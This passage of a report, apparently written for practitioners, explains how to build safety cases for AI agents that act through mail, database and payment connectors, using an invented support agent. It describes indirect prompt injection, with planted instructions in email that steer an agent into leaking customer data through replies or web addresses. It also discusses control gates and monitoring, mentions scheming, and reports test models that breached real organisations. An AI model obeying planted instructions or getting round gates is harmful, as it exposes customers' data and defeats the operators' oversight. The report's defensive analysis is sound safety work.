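# Safety cases for AI agents with tool connectors

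## What a safety case is and what a connector-based agent does

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, and since 2024 AI developers and government institutes have tried to apply the method to language models. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues note in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) that the most familiar definition comes from Defence Standard 00-56, the UK Ministry of Defence's safety management standard.

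Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and they require the objective to be an outcome. A record that the designers followed a standard, or that the testers used the best methods of the day, is therefore not enough without an explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable given that standard or those tests. The scope specifies the conditions under which the argument holds, so a case for one setting does not show that the system is safe in another. The developer has the burden of proof because the reader starts by presuming that the system is unsafe.

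Calling a system "acceptably safe" requires a measure of acceptable risk. In the six British industries reviewed in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), that measure is reasonable practicability, which dates back to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee. An operator must reduce a risk unless the money or effort required would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test applies to risks between those too great for the plant to run at all and those too small to need further work. AI agents have no measure with a comparable history, so whoever writes a safety case has to choose one and defend it. In a sketch for a general-purpose model, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A company whose agent answers customers' mail would more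 likely measure money lost and records disclosed.

The scope of the term "safety case" varies. According to *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, a safety case is all the documents an operator uses to demonstrate safety, and its main purpose is to give the operator the information needed to run the plant safely. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, likewise held that a safety case should first assure the operator and only then satisfy the regulator.

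### Goals instead of rules

A regulator can write detailed technical requirements and check that firms meet them. It can also set a goal, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable, and leave each firm to show how it will do so. British regulators moved towards setting goals over several decades, and the safety case became the usual way for a firm to show that it had met them.

Habli and colleagues give the reasons for the move. The people who design and run a plant know best how to make it safe, and fixed rules soon lag behind the technology in a fast-changing industry. Critics also held that rules encouraged bureaucratic safety management, in which a firm could satisfy every requirement without understanding its own risks. These arguments apply with some force to AI agents, whose models and tools change so quickly that a rule written a year ago may no longer be useful.

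This freedom means that somebody has to judge each argument on its merits, and Sujan and colleagues found that many sectors had only vague criteria for accepting a case. The change of approach confused some firms, which then needed detailed guidance from the regulator. Offshore managers also complained about paperwork. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), their greatest fear was that the supporting regulations would gradually bring back prescriptive rules.

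### From Windscale to language models

Accidents drove much of the early development of safety cases. A fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led Parliament to pass a licensing law in 1959, and the first safety cases are usually dated to the law's revision in 1965. A nuclear site licence in Britain still requires its holder to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

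The offshore industry adopted safety cases after the explosion on Piper Alpha on 6 July 1988, which killed 167 people. The government's early response included a rule of the older kind, the 1989 regulations on emergency pipeline valves. The 1992 regulations, which put Lord Cullen's main proposals into law, instead required each operator to submit a safety case for each installation, showing that it had adequate systems for managing safety and had reduced the risk from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. After 30 November 1995, no installation could lawfully operate on the UK continental shelf unless the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, had accepted its case. The regulator estimated that compliance cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion up to the end of that year.

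Defence followed in 1996, when the second issue of Defence Standard 00-56 made the safety case an essential part of buying military systems. In rail, privatisation mattered as much as the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988. The 1994 regulations had to coordinate a network now split among many companies, and the track company reviewed and approved the train operators' safety cases. The international standard ISO 26262 spread the practice in the car industry. Medicine adopted safety cases later and more narrowly, for infusion pumps in the United States and health software in the English National Health Service. Researchers still dispute whether safety cases prevent accidents, and aviation has very low accident rates although aircraft are certified without them.

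Safety engineers had for some years applied the method to AI built for a single purpose, such as neural networks that detect pedestrians, as Habli and colleagues describe. It reached general-purpose models in 2024, when Clymer and colleagues proposed it for advanced AI systems, citing its use in six British industries, and Buhl and colleagues made a similar proposal on similar grounds. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace how international reports on AI safety then took their definitions from these two papers, and how Anthropic and Google DeepMind brought safety cases into their own policies. In *Safety cases at AISI*, the UK government's AI Security Institute, then named the AI Safety Institute, announced a programme of safety case "sketches", which were partial arguments for models more advanced than any that existed, with guesses where evidence was missing.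 Institute researchers Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that they did not yet know how to argue robustly that a frontier system is safe.

Most of this work concerns what a model could do if it were misused or out of control, regardless of the product it is used in. Habli and colleagues call this "upstream" safety and contrast it with the older "downstream" kind, which deals with a particular system in a particular setting. An agent that answers mail for one company is a downstream problem. Whoever writes its safety case can list its tools, its permissions and the people a mistake would hurt, and can therefore make much more definite claims than they could for a general-purpose model. In a criticism that applies to both kinds, Feakins and colleagues say that AI developers tend to argue for safety at release, whereas older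 industries start the safety case during design and maintain it until they retire the system.

### How an agent acts through connectors

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software carries out the actions specified in that text and returns the results to the model. A connector is software that links the agent to an outside service, such as a mailbox, file store, customer database or payment system, so that the agent can read from it or act on it under permissions that somebody has granted.

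Before an agent starts a task, such as refunding a customer for a broken kettle, the surrounding software places a list of tools in the model's context, the text that the model processes each time it produces an output. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the values that a call must contain, which for a refund tool might be an order number and an amount. The model chooses among tools largely by reading their descriptions, so whoever writes a description also influences what the agent does. Adding "use this tool whenever a customer is unhappy" to the refund tool's description would change when the company gives refunds, even if its written policy stayed the same.

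An administrator, or sometimes the user, grants permission by authorising the connector to use an account. The service then typically issues a token, a digital key with a defined range of powers. For example, a token may allow its holder only to read mail, or to read and send it. The service checks the token when a request arrives but has no information about the model's reasons for the request. A permission therefore limits the damage from mistaken and malicious calls in the same way. It also allows every action within its range, including those nobody considered when granting it.

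To make the refund, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the tool's name, the order number and the amount. The model only writes this text. The surrounding software reads it and passes it to the connector, which sends the request to the payment service. The natural place for a gate, a check outside the model that allows or refuses a call, is between the model writing the call and the software carrying it out. A gate can compare the amount with a limit, or the recipient with a list, using the same fixed rules whatever the model has written.

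The service then returns a response, such as a confirmation, an error message, a customer's record or the full text of an email, and the software adds it to the model's context. The model processes the response and selects the next step, which may be another call. In a long task, the context fills with text from outside, some of it written by people the company doesn't know.

Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 and that other large AI companies later adopted. Without a common standard, developers had to write a separate link for each pairing of an agent with a service. With MCP, the provider of a service writes one server, a program that offers the service's tools in a standard format, and any agent software with an MCP client can use it. The client requests the server's list of tools, receives their names,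 descriptions and required inputs, and sends calls in a fixed form. MCP does not guarantee that a server's descriptions are honest or that the text it returns is harmless, so the company that connects the server to its agent has to check both. The server's list of tools can also change after the company has connected it.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Indirect prompt injection exploits the text that connectors return. An attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a shared file, and the agent may follow them as if its user had given them. The user may be innocent and may never see the instructions, whereas in a direct attack the person typing to the model is the one trying to misuse it.

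The weakness comes from how models take in text. A conventional program keeps its instructions separate from the data it handles. If a bug lets text in a customer's surname field run as a database command, engineers fix it. A language model receives the company's instructions, the customer's message and the contents of a record as one sequence. Developers mark the boundaries between these parts and train the model to give the company's instructions priority and treat returned text as information. The trained model tends to respect these boundaries, but nothing in its architecture enforces them, so whether an attack succeeds depends on the model, the wording and the attacker's persistence.

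The hard case is an agent that can read private data, read text from untrusted sources and send data out. Any outsider can then plant an instruction in that text telling the agent to find private data and send it to them. The agent doesn't need email to do this. If it can open web addresses, it can leak a customer's phone number by including it in the address it requests. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this kind of theft but not others. For example, an agent with no access to private data can still pay money to the wrong person.

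This combination is hard to defend against attack, and it is also hard to argue that it is safe. One reason is that the harmful action looks like the useful one. A support agent looks up a customer's order and emails the details, and theft involves the same lookup and the same email with the wrong recipient. A gate that blocked every message containing customer data would stop the agent from doing its job. The attacker also chooses the input, often after trying several, so handling a million ordinary messages without incident is little evidence that the agent will handle the next hostile one safely. Finally, the mail provider and the database provider may each have a good safety case for their own product, but the risk arises only when one agent uses both. Britain's railways had a similar problem after privatisation, when the safety of a journey came to depend on several companies.

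### A support agent with three connectors

This report illustrates the method with an online shop that uses an agent to answer its customers. The shop and all its figures are invented.

The agent has three connectors. The first lets it read the shop's support mailbox and send replies from the support address to any recipient. The second lets it read, but not change, every customer's records, including names, addresses and order histories. It needs access to all of them because it must be able to match a message from a stranger to an account. The third lets it issue refunds, but a member of staff must first approve any refund over £100. A gate between the agent and the payment service holds the payment credentials and checks each refund call against the limit and the approval records. Nobody reads the agent's replies before they go out.

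On an ordinary day the agent takes 4,000 outward actions, meaning tool calls that change something outside the agent. About 3,700 of these are emails and 300 are refunds. That is 1.46 million actions a year, so a fault affecting one in 100,000 would occur about 15 times.

The agent is an example of the hard case because anyone with an email address can send it text, it can read every customer's record, and it can write to anyone. A claim about its safety covers the whole deployment: the model, its instructions and the refund policy, the three connectors with their permissions, the gate, and the incoming mail. The same model with a read-only mailbox would therefore need a different safety case.

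### One argument in two notations

A long argument is hard to check in prose, so safety engineers usually draw it as a diagram. The two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York began developing in the early 1990s, and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the British consultancy Adelard.

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2021) defines six main elements of GSN. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, states a claim as a full sentence. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes how a goal follows from the goals beneath it. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence and makes no claim of its own, so its text is a noun phrase. Context fixes the meaning or range of a claim, an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a justification gives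 a reason for an element's presence or wording. Arrows with solid heads show support, and arrows with hollow heads show context. The arrows may never form a loop, because a goal would then support itself.

Here is a small part of the shop's case in GSN, with indentation in place of arrows:

- Goal G1: The agent issues no refund above the limit without approval.
  - Context C1: The limit is £100 per refund (an invented figure), and "approval" means a staff member's recorded consent to that refund.
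  - Strategy S1: Argument over the route from the agent to the payment service.
    - Assumption A1: Only staff can create an approval record.
    - Justification J1: The gate runs outside the model, so no text in the model's context can change its rules.
    - Goal G2: Every refund call from the agent passes through the gate.
      - Solution Sn1: Configuration record of the payment connector.
    - Goal G3: The gate refuses every refund call above the limit that lacks an approval.
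      - Solution Sn2: Gate test report.

CAE has fewer kinds of element. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. An argument gives the reason why the items below a claim are enough to support it, and evidence is whatever the author offers at the bottom. The same reasoning then reads:

- Claim 1: The agent issues no refund above £100 without a staff member's recorded approval.
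  - Argument: The gate is the only route to the payment service and blocks unapproved refunds above the limit, so claims 1.1 and 1.2 together establish claim 1, provided that only staff can create an approval record.
    - Claim 1.1: Every refund call from the agent passes through the gate.
      - Argument: The configuration shows that only the gate holds the payment credentials.
      - Evidence: Configuration record of the payment connector.
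    - Claim 1.2: The gate refuses every refund call above the limit that lacks an approval.
      - Argument: The tests cover amounts on both sides of the limit, with valid, missing and expired approvals.
      - Evidence: Gate test report.

The two versions have the same content but differ in emphasis. GSN gives the assumption its own symbol, which makes it easy to find, and the assumption applies to everything below the point where the author attaches it. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to. The CAE version puts the assumption inside the argument, next to the step that depends on it. It also explains why each piece of evidence is relevant to its claim, whereas GSN allows a goal to rest directly on a solution. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI safety case for citing evidence that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack without giving an argument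 that connects the evidence to that claim.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide gives a short list of moves for authors who do not know how to break a claim down. They can restate the claim more precisely, replace it with an equivalent one, divide it into parts, calculate it from other values, or support it directly with evidence. The shop's example divides the claim into two parts and supports each with evidence.

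Neither notation makes an argument true. The Safety-Critical Systems Club says this about GSN in its standard, and the nuclear regulator warns that a detailed diagram can give an illusion of rigour. But a diagram does make weaknesses easier to see. For example, context C1 sets the limit per refund, so the agent could pay the same customer £90 ten times in one afternoon and goal G1 would still be true.

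## From hazards to claims and the assumptions behind them

Goal G1 does not cover repeated small refunds because its author started from a control the shop already had, the gate, and wrote a claim to fit it. Safety engineers usually start by listing the losses they cannot accept. They then look for the states and actions that could cause those losses, and only then write claims that rule out those states and actions.

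### Losses, hazards and unsafe tool calls

Engineers in aviation and other high-risk fields use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for accidents that interactions between a system's parts could cause, even when no part fails. The method suits agents because connectors that are safe on their own can be dangerous in combination. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents that use tools.

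Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send email. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, and the user agrees to let the agent move the meeting. The agent's email to the user's colleagues then discloses the appointment, even though nobody attacked the agent and all three tools worked.

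Doshi and colleagues start with everyone an agent affects, including people who don't use it. They list what each person values and define a corresponding loss. For example, the user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The user's colleagues value timely notice, so another is hearing of a change too late. The analyst then works out which behaviour could cause each loss, decides which losses matter enough to prevent, and writes requirements for those.

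The full method also uses the concepts of hazards and control actions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. A control action is a command from one part of the system to another, and it is unsafe if it brings about a hazard. For an agent with connectors, the control actions are its tool calls.

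The people affected by the invented shop's agent include its customers and staff, but also people who never wrote to it, such as someone who received a gift and whose address is in the buyer's order history. The analysis gives three losses:

- L1: A person's data reaches someone with no right to it.
- L2: The shop pays out money that it does not owe.
- L3: A customer goes without a refund or an answer that the shop owes them.

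Four hazards could lead to them:

- H1: A message containing personal data is on its way to the wrong person.
- H2: The payment service has received an order for a refund that is not due or that nobody with authority has approved.
- H3: The agent is following the instructions of someone with no authority over it.
- H4: A harmful action has taken place and nobody at the shop knows.

For each tool, the analyst then asks how a call could create a hazard or directly cause a loss. The agent can cause harm by making a call, failing to make it, or making it at the wrong time.

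| Tool call | Harm if the agent makes it | Harm if the agent does not make it | Harm from bad timing or order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a reply | It sends one customer's address to another | A customer never learns that the shop refused a refund | It confirms a refund that the payment service later rejects |
| Issue a refund | It pays £400 that nobody approved | A customer with a broken kettle gets no money | After a slow response it repeats the order and pays twice |
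| Read a record | It brings a stranger's order history into the context, and a later reply includes it | It relies on the customer's own account of the order | It uses an address that the customer has since changed |

Several of these faults can occur without an attacker or a bad decision by the model. The double refund is an old problem in payment software, and a test of the model's judgement would not reveal it.

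Carlucci and colleagues derive constraints from the hazards in two forms. The first inverts the hazard, so H2 becomes "the payment service never receives an order for a refund above the limit without approval". The second is an if-then statement for when the hazard arises anyway: if a wrong message or refund goes out, the shop must find out and act in time to limit the loss. A claim in the safety case then states that the deployment meets a constraint. The shop leaves L3 out of its case at this stage because it expects a customer who gets no refund to write again. The analysis records this choice, which somebody could dispute.

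### From a requirement to a rule

Nobody can verify a requirement such as "leave private information out of notices" until it is written as a precise rule about tool calls. Doshi and colleagues write two such rules for the calendar agent. The first makes an event's details private to its attendees, makes anything derived from those details at least as private, and prohibits any email containing data that is private from its recipient. The second requires the agent to send each attendee one email after every change to an event.

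In Doshi and colleagues' design, software outside the agent intercepts each call and applies four lists. It always blocks some sequences of calls, requires others, allows others without asking, and refers doubtful ones to the user. These rules can conflict. For example, a cautious rule might ban all email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. The agent normally has to list events to find a clash, so the rule would also block the notices that coworkers need.

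The software can apply such rules only if it can identify private data. MCP, the common standard for connectors, has only a few optional labels, and its guidance is to treat tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues propose compulsory labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data are and how far to trust its output. Because the shop routinely has to send customers their own data, a plain "private" label would be too coarse. The shop would need a label that names the customer, which the proposed format allows.

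To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues described the calendar agent in Alloy, a language for writing logical models that a program can search for counterexamples. Without the rules, the search soon found a sequence in which private data was sent out by email. With them, it found no violation in any sequence up to a fixed length, and useful sequences such as rescheduling a meeting were still possible. The model assumes that every label is correct, so the rules would not protect private data that a server had labelled as public. Doshi and colleagues had also not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent.

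### What tests of the model may miss

Carlucci and colleagues asked which risks tests of the model alone would miss. They studied an imaginary AI company whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own software, and they reconstructed its safeguards from public documents. They used STPA and two related methods. In Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), the analyst reads a description of how an organisation plans to control a system and looks for missing parts. In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), the analyst examines how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause an accident even when every control works.

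The STECA analysis found that the public documents named no one to carry out four of the control actions, including pausing or restricting the agent. The documents described controls such as sandboxes, but not who kept the underlying rules up to date. They also assigned authority to widen the agent's use, but no matching authority to narrow it.

The STPA results were mostly about delay. In one scenario, the safety team and the shutdown mechanism both work, but the team orders the shutdown after the agent has done harm, either because the decision has to pass through a slow procedure or because the warning is waiting in a queue.

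The FRAM analysis produced four patterns, two of which apply to the shop. In the first, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code tends to confirm the stated intention instead of judging the code, even with plenty of time. The shop's staff would face the same problem if they saw the agent's reasons for a refund before they saw the order. In the second, the same pressures can weaken several safeguards together, so that one no longer makes up for another. Staff grant exceptions, remove alarms that have never caught anything and review more work in the same hours. The other two patterns are a new model arriving while the monitoring still suits the old one, and agent-written code becoming the standard for judging later code.

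Even a thorough test of the shop's model could not show whether the night shift is allowed to switch the agent off. But Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of their scenarios occurs in a real company. They worked from documents about how people are supposed to work and used a language model to suggest scenarios, and they accept that other analysts would draw the system differently. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it helps little with hostile email. The findings are best used as a list of things to check.

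### Which kinds of argument can carry a claim

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed four categories of argument for the safety of AI systems. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a given harm even if someone tried to make it. A control argument is that outside measures will prevent the harm, even though the system might otherwise be able to cause it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but will behave as its developers intend. A deference argument relies on the judgement of another AI system that people already have good reason to trust.

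Strict inability is of little use to the shop, because it bought the agent to send email and pay refunds. The agent cannot change a customer's record, but only because its token is read-only. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would class that limit as a control, because it comes from the software around the model, as a filter or permission does. A limit that comes from the model itself, such as a trained refusal, is classed as intrinsic. The distinction determines the evidence, since an administrator can inspect a permission but can only sample a model's refusals.

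Control arguments can therefore support most claims about connector-based agents, but a claim that hidden instructions do not affect the model needs a narrow trustworthiness argument about that one kind of behaviour. A deference argument would require an AI adviser already shown to have sound judgement on safety, and the shop has none.

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that many cases compare a system with a baseline without saying how much worse it may be. They offer four templates, each combining a type of claim with suitable arguments and evidence:

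- In the discovery template, the claim is that the system is safe for certain tasks under certain controls. Each hazard that testers find adds an explanation, a remedy and a new measurement.
- The marginal-risk template is for work with no correct answers to measure against. Its claim is that the new system is at least as safe as an existing one.
- The evolution template supports a claim that the system is still acceptably safe after an update.
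- The threshold template supports a claim that the system meets stated numerical limits, with reasons for choosing them.

Lee and colleagues apply the marginal-risk template to a government pilot in which a language model replaced one of the two people who score suppliers' bids. No bid has a true score, so they compare how consistent each pair of reviewers was on 200 synthetic cases. Inconsistency averaged 3.0% for two people and 2.8% for a person with the model, against a limit of 5%. They conclude that the agency can safely adopt the system.

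The evidence does not fully support the claim that the new process is at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. Two reviewers can agree on an unfair score, so agreement does not establish fairness. The difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a case in 200. Lee and colleagues also use the same symbol for the difference between the two processes and for the 2.8% rate, so it is unclear which one the 5% limit applies to. If it applies to the difference, inconsistency could rise to 8% and the system would still pass. If it applies to the rate, whether the system passes does not depend on the comparison with human reviewers.

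The shop uses fixed limits, though it could likewise claim that its agent misdirects no more email than its staff used to. That comparison would be a reasonable standard for honest mistakes but a poor one for attacks. Fraudsters deceive people by email too, but an attacker who finds wording that works on the agent can reuse it in every later message until somebody notices.

### The shop's four claims

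Each claim covers 90 days, during which the agent sends about 333,000 emails and issues about 27,000 refunds, for a total of about 360,000 outward actions. These figures and the limits below are invented.

- C1: The agent makes at most one unapproved external send per 100,000 outward actions.
- C2: The agent issues no refund above the limit without approval.
- C3: Text in incoming mail does not redirect the agent.
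- C4: The shop detects and reverses failures within an hour.

C1 comes from H1. The shop defines "unapproved" through a written policy, because no person approves the agent's replies before they go out. A message that contains data from a customer's record may go only to the email address on that record, and any other message may go only to the address that wrote in. A message that breaks this policy is an unapproved send. At the expected volume, C1 allows at most three unapproved sends in 90 days. It counts messages regardless of content, so an email that reveals one postcode counts the same as one that reveals 5,000 order histories. To cover that difference, the shop would need a separate limit on the number of records in a message.

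C2 comes from H2 and restates G1. It contains no rate because a gate with fixed rules can refuse every forbidden call, whereas a model's behaviour varies. C2 does not cover the ten payments of £90, so the shop must either add a claim about the total paid on each order or record that it accepts the risk.

C3 comes from H3, and its difficulty is in defining "redirect". Customers' emails are full of instructions that the agent is supposed to act on, such as "please refund my kettle". The shop therefore counts a text as redirecting the agent if it leads to a tool call that shop policy would not allow in response to an honest request from that sender. An email that makes the agent look up somebody else's order meets this definition, while a refund request that the agent grants does not.

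C4 comes from H4. The shop can sometimes cancel a refund, but it cannot unsend an email, so for messages "reverse" has to mean stopping the agent if the fault may recur, asking the recipient to delete the message, and telling the person whose data it contained. If its work is spread evenly over the day, the agent sends about 150 emails an hour. A fault that misdirected every email would therefore break C1 in under two minutes, well within the hour C4 allows. Meeting C4 would limit the damage from such a fault but would not prevent the breach of C1.

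The claims also differ in how much they depend on the model. C2 can hold when C3 is false, because the gate does not depend on the model, though an attacker could still collect refunds of £99. No gate checks the agent's email, so a successful attack through the mailbox is likely to make both C1 and C3 false.

### Assumptions and who can check them

Each claim depends on conditions that the argument takes as true. Sorting them by kind helps to find the person who could check them.

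| Kind | What the shop's case takes as true | Claims that depend on it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider runs the same model that the shop tested | C1, C3 | The provider; the shop sees only a version name |
| Tool descriptions | The model receives the descriptions that the shop approved | C1, C3 | The shop, by comparing them with a saved copy |
| Permissions | Only the gate holds the payment credentials, and only staff can create approvals | C2 | The shop's administrator |
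| Third-party servers | The mail, database and payment services carry out calls as written and return accurate data | C1, C2, C4 | Each provider; the shop can test samples |
| User attention | Staff examine a refund before they approve it, and respond to alerts | C4, and the purpose of C2 | The shop's managers, with planted test cases |
| Network limits | The agent's software can reach only the three services, and the payment service only through the gate | C1, C2 | The network administrator, by attempting forbidden connections |

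The shop's weakest assumptions are about the model. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and can change without notice. Even if the version stays fixed, the shop knows little about how the developer trained the model to treat instructions in returned text. It would help to have a component safety case, which covers the model alone and which a customer could build into its own case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, report that developers of frontier models do not currently make such cases available. For a trial with a fictional robotics company, they used a Google DeepMind document that they call only a "potential" component case. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people who run it, a different risk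 from a hidden instruction in a customer's email.

The shop has more influence over tools and servers. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a company can probably trust the labels on tools it built itself, and that for other tools it should use only trusted vendors or require certification. A shop with three connectors can manage that, but the assumption would be much harder to defend if the agent searched an open market for its own tools.

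User attention is easy to overlook because C2 can be true without it. A member of staff who approves every refund without reading the request still creates an approval, and the gate lets the payment through. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for confirmation stop paying attention to them, and propose asking only when a decision could lead to a real loss. If 30 (another invented figure) of the shop's 300 daily refunds exceed £100, staff will approve or refuse 2,700 requests in 90 days. A manager can test their attention by planting requests that staff should refuse.

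### Contracts between the parts

One part of a system can sometimes guarantee what another part assumes. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers give each part a contract that states what it guarantees if its assumption holds. The shop's gate guarantees that no refund order above the limit passes without an approval, assuming that only staff can create approvals. If the staff login system guarantees that assumption, the remaining doubt is about the login system's own assumptions, such as that staff do not share passwords.

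*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to propose a general design for agents. In its example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit three rooms before 3 pm, bring water where needed and disturb nobody at rest. A "user" layer checks the robot's plan against the request, the rules and ethical limits before the robot observes anything. An "operational" layer checks current conditions, removes from the plan a room that is closed for a clinical procedure, and lets the robot use a dim corridor at reduced speed. A "functional" layer supervises the robot's movement, including its distance from people and the force of its arm. Each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption.

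The contracts hold with certain probabilities, written *p*<sub>U</sub>, *p*<sub>O</sub> and *p*<sub>F</sub> for the three layers. The robot is safe only if all three guarantees hold, which gives a lower limit:

P(safe) ≥ *p*<sub>U</sub> + *p*<sub>O</sub> + *p*<sub>F</sub> − 2

If each layer holds in 999 cases out of 1,000, the robot is safe in at least 997. The limit is valid whether or not the layers tend to fail together. An exact value needs conditional probabilities:

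P(safe) = *p*<sub>U</sub> × *p*<sub>O|U</sub> × *p*<sub>F|OU</sub>

The second factor is the probability that the operational guarantee holds when the user guarantee does, and the third is the probability that the functional guarantee holds when both others do. Nobody can yet estimate these factors reliably for a language-model agent, because each of its steps depends on the earlier ones and a new model requires new estimates. Bensalem and colleagues call their formulas a target for certification and do not claim that anyone can use them to certify a system today.

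Each of these layers deals with a different danger, so their failure rates add up, and a strong layer cannot make up for a weak one. To meet a limit of one failure per 100,000 actions under the first formula, the three rates must sum to no more than that. Two filters that look for the same misdirected email do back each other up, because the email escapes only if both miss it. But they may share a weakness, so a shop that multiplied the failure rates of two filters built on the same model could badly underestimate its risk.

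Bensalem and colleagues go further and argue that no single layer can make an agent safe, because the information needed for the three checks becomes available at different times. They cite a 2024 benchmark on which none of sixteen agents scored above 60% for safety. Scores were far lower for safe behaviour (30.4%) than for safe content (68.4%). They accept that these results are consistent with their argument but do not prove it.

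An appendix limits the claim to cases where somebody must authorise the plan before the agent observes anything, the safety of the surroundings depends on what the agent then finds, and the safety of the movement depends on the movement as it happens. It also counts a single component that makes all three checks in sequence as three layers with hidden boundaries. That definition makes a counterexample impossible, since any single component that did the whole job would count as three layers. The practical advice still holds, because separate checks are easier to measure and audit than checks inside one program.

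The conditions only partly fit the shop. One gate is enough to enforce C2, because the amount and the approval record are both available when the refund call arrives. C4 depends on information that exists only after the action, such as a complaint, so no check before the call can establish it. The shop therefore needs at least one check before the action and one after it. Nothing in its work closely resembles the movement of a robot's arm. The main difficulty is the user layer, whose contract assumes that an authorised person made the request. Anyone with an email address can send the shop a request, and the agent has to read the text, which may contain an attack, before it can plan a reply.

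### When an assumption is false

In the classical form of this reasoning, a guarantee lapses completely once its assumption is false. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed an example from its own testing (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, 2026). It had misconfigured some evaluations, dating back to April, so test systems that were supposed to be offline were not, and the tests affected three real organisations.

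A tester can reasonably let a model attack targets that exist only inside a closed network, but this justification depends on the network being closed. If it is open, a model that follows the test instructions exactly can harm outsiders, and the problem will not show up in its test score. Even good evidence about the model may therefore support no conclusion about whether the test is safe.

Bensalem and colleagues suggest contracts in which a small departure from an assumption weakens the guarantee only a little. That might work for a corridor slightly darker than expected, but a single open connection to the internet may defeat isolation. Checking isolation directly takes little effort. Before each run, a program inside the test system tries to reach an outside address, and the run goes ahead only if the attempt fails. The shop can do the same by trying to reach the payment service without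 going through the gate.

### Whether AI safety cases start too late

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that most safety cases for AI come too late and skip the analysis described here. In their view, safety management always begins by defining the system and identifying its hazards. Engineers try to eliminate each hazard, reduce the risk from those that remain, and record what they decide to accept. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that firing birds into it is only one step in showing that it is safe.

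Feakins and colleagues also object to how some AI researchers choose their hazards. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm. They also argue that the record of safety cases in other industries cannot justify using them for AI if researchers adopt the name without the techniques. They concede that some AI papers, including the one by Buhl and colleagues, briefly mention steps during development.

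Lee and colleagues give the best reply, although they did not write it as one. The traditional method requires a full list of hazards before operation begins. They consider this infeasible for AI systems because developers discover some capabilities and risks only by testing a model in realistic conditions. If they are right, no one could offer more than a safety case that grows as testers find new hazards.

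That is a good reason not to demand a complete list at the outset, especially for a general-purpose model, but a partial list is still worth making at the start. Carlucci and colleagues applied the standard procedures of STPA and STECA to a coding agent with little adaptation, and only FRAM needed a changed assumption. For a deployment as narrow as the shop's, the first list takes a few days' work and can change the design. For example, the mail connector can write to any recipient, which few replies require. Restricting it to the address that wrote in would stop an attacker from having data sent to an address of their choice, though the agent could still answer an impostor. The shop could make that change in an afternoon before launch, and C1 would then need less support from tests of the model. The shop cannot extend the analysis back to the model's training, because the developer made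 those decisions, and without a component safety case the shop has to treat their results as an assumption.

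## What tests, recorded runs and enforced limits can establish

The shop has four claims and a list of the conditions they depend on, and now it needs evidence. It could collect test reports, logs of past conversations, the model developer's published scores, and a proof about the gate. Some of these support much stronger conclusions than others, and listing many of them under one claim can make a weak case look strong.

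Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, begins by fixing what the evidence is about. He describes a deployment as a tuple, an ordered list of parts:

Σ = (*M*, *P*, *S*, *T*, Π, *E*)

*M* is the model with its settings, *P* the prompt, *S* the policy and procedure documents, *T* the tools, Π the permissions and *E* the environment, including the users and their mix of tasks. A change to any part may change the agent's behaviour, so Huang counts the result as a new deployment. If the shop rewrites its refund policy, last month's tests were run on a different system, and the shop needs a further argument before it can use them.

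Evidence about a deployment can support four kinds of conclusion:

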